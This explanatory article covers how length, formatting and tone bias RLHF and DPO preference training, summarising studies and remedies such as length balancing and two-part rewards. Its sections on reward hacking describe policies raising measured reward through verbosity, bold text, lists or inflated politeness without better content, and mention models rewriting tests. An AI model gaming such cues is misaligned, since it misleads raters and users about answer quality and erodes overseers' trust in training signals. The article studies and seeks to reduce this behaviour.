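# How length, formatting and tone win preference comparisons, and whether refreshing the data helps

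## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Developers train chatbots partly on pairwise comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these picks makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for this, and it played a large part in the success of ChatGPT.

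A well-documented weakness of this method is that raters tend to pick answers that are longer, use more headings and bullet points, or sound more confident and agreeable. Length, bold text and tone are surface cues, meaning features of style that can change without the content improving. A model trained on raters' picks can therefore raise its score by changing its style. Researchers have found this in open datasets, on a public leaderboard and in a deployed product. Developers have tried to stop it, for instance by collecting fresh comparisons on the newest model's answers. Whether a fix works depends on where in the process the cue takes effect.

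### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model trained only on web text continues a prompt rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore first train the model on many questions with good answers, until it answers reliably. All the later steps start from this model.

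Next, developers collect preference data. The starting model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks one as better. The rater may be a paid annotator, a user or another language model (an AI judge). Developers ask for a choice instead of a grade because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, comparisons are often easier and more reliable than numerical scores. But a choice does not record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this loss with two kinds of answer. Raters always value the plain kind at 1. They value the other kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the remaining 60%, where they overlook its merit. The plain kind wins most of the votes, although raters value the other kind four times as much on average.

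A reward model then turns the votes into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for any answer. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the number is no absolute measure of quality. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded votes are as probable as it can make them, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The formula leaves room for noise, and it needs to. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both among annotators and between annotators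 and researchers.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process often ends in nonsense text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model. For each answer the cost is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has raised that answer's probability, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. The policy that strikes the best balance has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

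$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / $\beta$).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this formula so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. It then trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its objective has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so bias in the votes also affects the policy.

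Comparisons are now only one part of the training a model gets after it learns from web text. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check answers and reward the model for correct ones. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released that September still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, and no program can check most of what people ask a chatbot for.

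### Why surface cues get in

Some of the influence of style is intended. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, and a reader who asks how to sleep better may well find a short list more useful than a dense paragraph. Style becomes a problem when people choose an answer because its length, formatting or tone suggests content that it lacks.

Length is partly informative, because a longer answer often contains another step, a caveat or an example. It is also visible at a glance, whereas checking a factual claim takes minutes and sometimes expertise. Casper and colleagues point out that many annotators are paid per example, which gives them an incentive to cut corners. More time alone would not fix this. In one experiment they cite, people looking for errors in model-written summaries missed over half of the critical ones even with no time limit. A rater in that position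 relies on what is easy to see, such as a confident tone.

How much of this ends up in the trained model? Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the answer for a simplified version of DPO, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features and score gaps stay small. Take one feature that carries real quality and one surface cue, both scaled to the same size. Their equations then give the cue a weight of

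$$w_{\text{cue}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{cue}} - \rho\, m_{\text{quality}}}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where each $m$ is the average lead of chosen over rejected answers on that feature, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two leads. Moya and colleagues conclude that the cue generically gets some weight, either because chosen answers have more of it or because it travels with quality.

The weight is zero only when $m_{\text{cue}} = \rho\, m_{\text{quality}}$, meaning that chosen answers are longer by exactly the amount that their better content would explain. This requires raters to ignore length and the model to measure quality as easily as it counts words. The second condition seems very unlikely to hold in practice. Any network can detect length from the text, but truth is hard to detect, so length still helps predict votes even if every rater ignored it.

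More votes of the same kind do not remove the problem. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into two parts. Estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the error from a change in how the cue relates to quality does not. The more basic reason is that surface cues also correlate with one another. Suppose that in every training pair the longer answer is also more confident and more complete. Reward models that scored only word count, only tone or only completeness would all predict the votes equally well, so no one could tell from the comparisons which of the three the rater cared about.

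Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, encountered these correlations when they tried to remove one cue. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against a reward model and subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model's average stated confidence in its answers also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on free-form trivia questions dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, neither figure moved from the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the shift, not RLHF itself. Their explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models treat unhedged text as confident.

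### A worked example

In an invented example, answer A has a quality of 1.0 and answer B has a quality of 0.8. B is one standard deviation longer, which adds 0.5 to its score from this rater. The rater therefore scores B at 1.3 and A at 1.0, and by the Bradley-Terry formula A, the better answer, wins only about 43% of the time. If the two answers had equal quality, the same length effect would give the longer one 62% of the votes.

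Training can greatly amplify a mild bias, such as a 62–38 split in favor of the longer of two equally good answers. Suppose the reward model has learned the rater's scores perfectly, so the longer answer has a reward advantage of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of the longer answer by exp(0.5 / 0.1) = $e^5$, or about 148. If the starting model wrote the two equally often, the trained model writes the longer one more than 99% of the time.

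| Pair | Votes for the longer answer | Its share of the policy's output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, length adds 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| Longer answer worse by 0.2, length adds 0.5 | 57% | 95% |
| Longer answer worse by 0.2, length adds nothing | 45% | 12% |

The amplification comes from $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would produce the two equally good answers in the ratio 62 to 38, matching the vote. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates every preference in the data, whether or not it is sound. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so, as Lamparth and colleagues stress, two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. The factor of 148 describes the formula's optimum. Real training runs stop earlier and search imperfectly, so they would probably show a smaller factor.

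### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward, and shows that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, which makes the label less useful for telling bad cases from harmless ones.

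In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use the starting model's true reward as the threshold for reward hacking. A policy that maximises the proxy reward is hacking if it scores below that threshold, a test that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must also be reasonable to begin with, since nobody would call it hacking if a developer optimised the exact opposite of the goal and got bad results.

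Style gaming can be reward hacking in the strict sense or only in the looser one. In the pair where the longer answer is worse by 0.2, a starting model that writes A and B equally often has an average quality of 0.90 and an average measured reward of 1.15. At the optimum, the measured reward rises to 1.29 while quality falls to 0.81, so this is reward hacking in the strict sense. When the two answers are equally good, the measured reward also rises but quality doesn't change. That is hacking only in the looser sense, unless quality includes the reader's time, which seems fair to include when a chatbot writes three paragraphs where one line would do. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) class verbosity, formatting tricks and inflated politeness as "feature-level" exploitation, the most common form in their survey, and distinguish it from more serious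 forms such as rewriting the tests that a program must pass.

### Rater, reward model, optimisation

Casper and colleagues sort the failures of RLHF by the stage at which they arise, and the same division serves for surface cues.

Bias in the training signal can come from the rater. In the worked example all of it does, because the reward model reproduces the rater's votes without error and those votes favour length. A more accurate reward model would only copy the bias more exactly, and new votes from the same rater would have the same bias. An AI judge can fail in the same way because it has its own stylistic biases.

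A reward model can be wrong even when every vote is sound. Suppose raters preferred long answers because those answers contained more, and never saw one padded with repetition. A reward model that learned to favor length from those votes will also score padded answers highly. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of error to the small amount of feedback that developers can afford, which means the model has to extrapolate to answers unlike those in its training data. New votes can help here if the pairs include padded answers.

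Optimisation amplifies any errors in the scores it is given. It also selects for them, because training makes the answers with the most inflated scores more probable. A stricter KL penalty limits this, but it weakens the effect of a high score whether or not the score is deserved. At $\beta = 0.1$, a true quality advantage of 0.2 multiplies an answer's relative probability by 7.4, but at $\beta = 1$ by only 1.2. A developer who reduces the length effect this way therefore also loses most of the gain in quality.

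The policy also writes the answers that raters compare in the next round. Casper and colleagues warn that overrated features become steadily more common in those answers, while underrated ones disappear. For example, if the policy stops writing short answers, raters can no longer choose them.

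## Longer answers in three open datasets

By 2023 several teams had noticed that RLHF makes a model's answers longer. Most attributed this to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the last step of training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the measured improvement came from the extra length, and found that nearly all of it did on one of its three datasets. The models were small and are now long outdated, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. The experiments remain useful because they examine the labels, the reward model and the optimisation separately.

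### The data and the models

The three datasets get their labels from different sources. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, and human annotators chose the winners. Stack contributes 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that nobody compared. A language model wrote one reply under a prompt meant to produce a good answer and the other under a prompt meant to produce a bad one, for example by asking for unhelpful outputs, and the first reply is labeled the winner.

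For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in early 2023. They judged the policies with the simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), about a dozen combinations of prompts and OpenAI models that stand in for a pool of human raters. The simulated annotators compared two policies' answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

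### From a slight imbalance to longer answers

A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It agrees somewhat more often on the other two datasets, but not often enough to suggest that the labels mainly reflect length.

The reward models' scores follow length much more closely. Singhal and colleagues computed the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight generated answers to the same prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Training against these reward models more than doubled the average length of WebGPT answers, from 100 to 230 tokens.

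| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the labelled winner | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model agrees with the label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from a length-stratified comparison. The team sorted the answers of the starting model and the trained policy into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 between answers of similar length, so almost all of the gain came from a shift toward longer answers.

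The 2% is less reliable than it looks, because the trained WebGPT answers were so long that they hardly overlapped in length with the original ones. The team repeated the comparison on a policy trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept its answers shorter. In that run, 15% of the gain remained, though the gain itself was only 0.20. The Stack figure is unreliable for a different reason. Its starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to raise its reward by writing more.

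The measure also attributes to length the effect of any content that normally comes with it. One of the study's sample questions asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model picks paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, then explains at length why a magnet is no use for glass, cups, salt or sand. The second answer is better but also padded. Comparing answers of equal length shows how much of a gain goes along with length, but not how much of it is padding.

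### Length as the only reward

The next experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks at nothing but the number of tokens:

$$R = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1 \right|$$

$L$ is a target length, set to 156 tokens on WebGPT. There, a 100-token answer scores 0.64, a 156-token answer scores 1, and longer answers score below 1. The team tried this with and without the KL penalty. As a cruder baseline, they had the starting model write eight answers and picked the longest. This table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

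| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, sampling error alone is about two points, so the first two rows are tied, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than counting tokens.

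Length alone doesn't explain the AI judges' preferences in the rest of the table. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won with answers of 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and didn't win. On RLCD, dropping the KL penalty made the answers much longer but removed nearly all of the advantage. Singhal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the penalty discourages repetition and other odd text, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. If they are right, the length-only policy's answers did improve a little, and the learned reward added nothing that these judges could detect.

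### Why a weak imbalance gives a strong correlation

A correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, not how steeply. Suppose a reward model has learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would score the longer answer only ln(55.7/44.3), or 0.23, higher. Its scores could still correlate almost perfectly with length, because nothing else would affect them.

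Optimisation amplifies even a gap that small. At the team's KL coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by roughly 300.

The strong correlation suggests that the reward models had learned little besides length. The researchers trained them for five passes through the data and recorded how far the chosen answer's score exceeded the rejected one's for every pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, which means the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. It became confident on only a small number of pairs, and in those it usually scored the longer answer higher. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in the pairs it got confidently right, and the shorter one in the great majority of the pairs it got confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset with the smallest gain at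 equal length.

Moya and colleagues' theory of DPO offers a possible reason why models learn to favor length so early. At the first training step, each feature's weight changes in proportion to how much chosen answers exceed rejected ones on that feature, on average. If chosen answers are even slightly longer, the weight on length therefore starts to rise immediately. A kind of quality that the network can't yet detect has no such effect, however much raters cared about it.

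In this case, the learned reward causes most of the lengthening. The labels favour longer answers only slightly, and in RLCD no rater could have caused that preference. PPO magnified an error already present in the reward model. A separate reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons gave longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against it did not make answers longer. Training with DPO instead of PPO still lengthened answers on all three main datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

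### Trying to remove the length effect

Singhal and colleagues first changed the optimisation without changing the reward models. They tripled the KL penalty, subtracted points for length, left overlong answers out of training, or rescaled the rewards by their recent average and spread. Most of the runs that worked produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but all of them still produced longer answers than the starting model and ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO. Several runs didn't work. With a length penalty, for example, the reward didn't rise on WebGPT or Stack.

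Rescaling cut the average answer on WebGPT to 128 tokens, about 100 fewer than with ordinary PPO, and the AI judges still preferred the rescaled policy's answers 49% of the time. The extra tokens in ordinary PPO's answers had apparently not improved them. Rescaling did worse on the other two datasets, with win rates of 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD.

The more direct remedy was length balancing. If the data contain more pairs in which the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, balancing throws out the surplus. After doing this for every size of gap, the "pick the longer one" rule is right half the time. The results differed sharply between datasets:

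- On Stack the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred it to ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The reward model's accuracy did drop, from 70% to 61.9%.
- On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Answers got a little shorter, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.
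- On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell too, from 61.5% to 52.6%. Without length, this reward model was close to guessing.

The WebGPT result could mean that the labels reflect little besides length and noise, or that Llama-7B was too weak to learn anything else from them. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT with a somewhat better model, Vicuna-7B. The correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11, much as before, but accuracy fell only from 62% to 59%. So the earlier drop to near-chance accuracy was at least partly due to the model.

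Bu and colleagues also found that balancing made the reward model less likely to overrate long answers but more likely to underrate good long ones. Its error rate fell from 64% to 37% on pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer, and rose from 19% to 44% on pairs in which they chose the longer one.

The equations of Moya and colleagues predict something like this. Balancing sets the average length lead, $m_{\text{cue}}$, to zero, which makes the weight of length in their formula negative whenever longer answers tend to be better. If longer answers usually contain more but win only half the time, the best-fitting model penalizes length. Across the training pairs, this penalty exactly cancels the extra reward that long answers get for quality, so reward and length look unrelated. But the shorter of two equally good answers now scores higher, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that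 a reward model handles length correctly.

RLCD is an exception, since its correlation remained after balancing. One possible reason is that balancing equalises length only in the training pairs, whereas Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on newly generated answers. The chosen RLCD replies all came from prompts for good answers and may share other traits, such as more description, that make new answers both longer and higher-scoring. This is a guess, as the team says only that the bias may be harder to remove in RLCD.

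A third approach added 25% more training pairs, each made of an answer that had lost its own comparison and an answer to a different question. The label always favoured the on-topic answer. This cut the correlation to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD without any loss of accuracy. Unlike balancing, the extra pairs gave the reward model something easy to learn besides length. The results for the policies were less encouraging. WebGPT answers shrank to 139 tokens with no clear downside, but Stack answers stayed as long as before and RLCD answers grew longer than under ordinary PPO.

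No remedy worked on all three datasets. More pairs of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the reward models couldn't distinguish between the two answers in most pairs.

### How far the result holds

The most obvious doubt is that the AI judges may themselves favour length. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the 62% its developers measured for human raters. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and therefore rely more on other measures. The problem makes the win rates weaker evidence, including those of the length-only reward, but it doesn't affect the correlations or the equal-length comparison, because neither involves a judge.

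There is also some evidence from human comparisons. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF, which lengthened answers by about a third in the model based on Alpaca and by 2% and 7% in the other two. The correlations between reward and length ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, weaker than in Singhal's datasets. The Alpaca model had the weakest correlation but the largest growth, so the correlation is a poor guide to how much training will lengthen answers.

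As a remedy, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together. The second was much smaller, learned faster and saw inputs blurred with random noise, so that it would pick up crude patterns such as length and leave the rest to the main model. They then discarded the smaller model and trained the policy on the main one. The Alpaca model's answers were 15% shorter than under ordinary RLHF, and human annotators gave them a win rate of 57%, with ties counting as half. The margin is modest and the team calls the number of samples limited, but the result suggests that people did not miss the extra text.

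*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a similar jump in length on a task that calls for brevity, summarising Reddit posts. The preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet RLHF doubled the length of the model's summaries, even when the reward was an average over several separately trained reward models. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, but these models all overrated length.

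The evidence suggests that greater scale alone did not remove the length bias, though the small size of the models is a fair objection. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model with 13 billion parameters was only marginally more accurate. In Bu and colleagues' tests on WebGPT, the correlation was 0.44 for the newer Llama 3 8B and 0.27 for Vicuna-13B, lower than for Vicuna-7B but still present. These results are weak evidence about models of the size that companies now deploy.

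Length can be a good reason to prefer an answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as trustworthiness, and the amount of information, which does. Bu and colleagues add that the right amount depends on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a hard topic probably wants several paragraphs, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants the name of a compound. On this view, Singhal's 2% is not an estimate of how much of the improvement was real, since some of the added length was presumably useful.

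The effect is not universal either. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues did not find it in some combinations of model and dataset. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness in answers to school mathematics questions, while state-of-the-art models could make the opposite error and penalise it.

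## Bold text and lists: how under one per cent of the data can set a preference

Every answer has a length, so any comparison can teach a reward model about length, but formatting is much rarer. In UltraFeedback, a large open collection of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, only about 3% of answers contain bold text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed that a few hundred comparisons can give a reward model a strong preference for bold, which training then spreads through the policy's answers. The study's models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo and versions of Llama 3 8B, are far behind today's, but it traced one cue from the preference labels to the finished policy.

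### Which formats win

Zhang and colleagues first counted how often each format appears in the answers that humans and GPT-4 chose and rejected. The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. GPT-4's choices come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Share of answers with the format | Humans: chosen | Humans: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
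|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone ("Sure, ...") | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emojis | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.99% | 1.40% |
| Links | 1.20% | 1.08% | 1.58% | 1.32% |
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |

Humans and GPT-4 lean the same way on length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favours emojis and links but humans don't. The human votes slightly favour both, but only by about 55 answers for emojis and 60 for links out of nearly 50,000, so chance could explain much of the difference.

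Counts like these can't show that judges preferred an answer because of its format. GPT-4 wrote one of the two answers in every AlpacaEval pair. If its answers were better than most of the other models' answers and also used more bold, a judge that ignored formatting would produce a similar gap.

To isolate the effect of each format, the team had seven small open models answer Chatbot Arena prompts, picked answers that used the format, and made a copy of each without it. This gave 200 matched pairs per format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and rated the other 19% as ties. Bold's win rate was 89.5% with each tie counted as half a win, and emojis and links each reached about 87%. Lists had less effect. GPT-4 Turbo rated 53% of those pairs as ties, though it preferred the list in nearly all the others.

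Open reward models varied more. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities, preferred bold in 98% of pairs but was neutral on lists. FsfairX preferred bold in 95.5% of pairs and emojis in only 15%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because a reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, and even a slightly higher score for the bold version counts as a full win. The percentages measure how often a format raises the score, not by how much.

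Formatting can also outweigh a difference that the judge noticed. In one of the team's examples, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers correctly reach about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred answer B, which has more rigorous notation. After the team bolded parts of answer A, GPT-4 preferred A.

### A preference from a few hundred pairs

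Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They selected UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer had a clearly higher grade and deleted the samples that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of matched pairs, always labelling the formatted version as the winner, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. This table gives the model's win rates for formatted answers on the 200 test pairs, with separate training runs for bold and lists.

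| Matched pairs added | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The selection held 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. A hundred pairs were enough to move the preference for lists by 20 points, but bold text needed more. With 200 test pairs, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the rise from 57.5% to 61% could be noise, but the rise to 88% is too large to be.

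Under one per cent of the data could set the preference because the rest contained no examples of the format. The added pairs were the only evidence about it, and they all favoured formatted text. They were also unusually clear evidence because only the format differed within each pair, so the model could predict the label only by scoring formatted text higher. The same few hundred pairs would probably have less effect in a dataset where formatted answers lost as often as they won.

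Ordinary data can have the same effect, though. When the team left the formatted answers in the UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model preferred bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The labels favour bold only slightly. In a standard version of the dataset, 3.2% of chosen answers and 2.6% of rejected ones contain it. Zhang and colleagues suggest the difference is small because GPT-4 graded four separate qualities, such as truthfulness, and the average grade decided the winner. So better instructions to the rater did not prevent a strong bias in the reward model. The length experiments also showed a weak imbalance in the labels and a strong one in the scores.

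The labels don't fully determine a model's preference for bold either. Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter chatbot, was trained with DPO on that standard version of UltraFeedback, and the reward implied by its probabilities favoured bold in only 37.5% of pairs. The starting model may explain some of the difference. Llama 3 8B already uses bold in 54% of its answers to AlpacaEval prompts, which might also be why its reward model leaned towards bold before the team added any biased pairs.

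### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then tested how far a policy would exploit the bias. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that almost never used bold, and trained it against a reward model biased towards both bold and lists. They compared three methods:

- In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst of the five, and the policy trained on all the resulting pairs at once.
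- In iterative DPO, the team split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the newest policy wrote the answers for each round.
- In PPO, the policy wrote new answers throughout training.

The reward model stayed the same throughout. It was a frozen judge, which labelled new answers but never learned from new judgements.

| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length | School maths |
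|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27% | 10% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 45% | 21% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 56% | 33% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 47% | 29% | 73.6% |

After one round on 20,000 pairs, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy was after 60,000. Tripling the number of comparisons between the starting model's answers therefore added little bias, but two more rounds with new answers and the same judge added a lot. A developer who refreshes the answers but keeps the same judge can make the bias towards a surface cue worse.

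A likely reason is that DPO can only reinforce formats that the policy already produces. The starting model used bold in 0.37% of its answers. If its five answers to each prompt were independent, only about 1.8% of prompts, or 1,100 of the 60,000, would have had at least one answer with bold text. By the end of the first round, the policy used bold in roughly 4.2% of its answers. At that rate, the share would rise to 19%, or about 3,900 of the next 20,000 prompts. Each round therefore produced many more pairs in which the bias could determine the winner.

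The KL penalty may also have contributed to the increase. In each round of iterative DPO, the team measured the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original model. Under the formula for the optimal policy, each round then multiplies the odds of a bold answer by exp(gap / $\beta$), so three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ allow as much drift as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. PPO's penalty was also looser, starting at 0.01. The experiment shows that a frozen judge can amplify a bias over several rounds, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new answers from that of the looser penalty.

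The extra formatting did not clearly make the answers worse. PPO lost about three points on school maths, but iterative DPO gained almost four and scored about the same as the starting model on competition maths and coding. Iterative DPO's AlpacaEval win rate also tripled, though GPT-4 judges that benchmark and its length correction does not adjust for bold text. On this evidence, the policy hacked the reward only in the looser sense.

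None of this requires injected bias. Another team, RLHFlow, had applied iterative DPO to the same starting model, using a reward model trained on a larger set of preference data. Its policy used bold in 41.5% of answers, more than any of the deliberately biased policies. Selection without training can also increase the use of bold. When the doubly biased reward model picked the best of several answers from the standard Llama 3 8B chatbot, the share of picks with bold rose from 43% to 52% as the number of candidates grew.

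### Taking the format out of the reward

The simplest remedy, deleting every pair that contains a formatted answer, removed 57% of the data. The resulting reward model was close to neutral, preferring bold 49% of the time and lists 52.5%. But it was less accurate in all four categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, falling from 98% to 92% on ordinary chat and from 83% to 76% on safety.

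A two-part reward keeps the data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, developed it to deal with length, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to formatting. The last layer of the reward model outputs two scores, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_F$ for format. Training requires their sum to predict the votes, so the model can still account for raters who like bold text, but an added term pushes that liking into $r_F$. The developer then discards $r_F$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone. In simplified form the loss is

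$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_F) + \lambda \left( |\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_F, n) \right)$$

where $\Delta$ means the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The count $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer (tokens, in the original version for length), and $\rho$ is a correlation across a batch of answers. The logarithm is the usual loss for a reward model. The bracket reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with the format and the format score follows it perfectly. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the bracket gets. (Zhang and colleagues write that they keep the format score, apparently a slip, since that score is the one trained to follow the format.)

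With $\lambda = 0.1$, the preference for bold fell from 89% to 56%, but accuracy on ordinary chat also fell, from 98% to 84%. Bold text is rare, so many batches contained none and the correlation was unstable. The team therefore grouped pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the correlation term for batches without it. The preference for bold then fell to 54.5%, and chat accuracy returned to 98%. A version that covered both formats reached 50.5% for bold and 53% for lists, also with little or no loss of accuracy.

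Chen and colleagues compared the two-part reward with changes to the optimisation as ways to control length. A stricter KL penalty kept answers short but lowered their win score. Subtracting points for length worked better, but the policies trained on the two-part reward did best at equal length.

Like length balancing, the correlation term can overcorrect and penalise the format. Matched pairs are a more direct check, and on these the corrected models still chose the formatted response slightly more than 50% of the time, so they don't seem to have been overcorrected. Zhang and colleagues tested their corrected reward model by re-ranking existing chatbots, which is weaker evidence than training a policy on it would give. Llama 3 70B fell three places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two.

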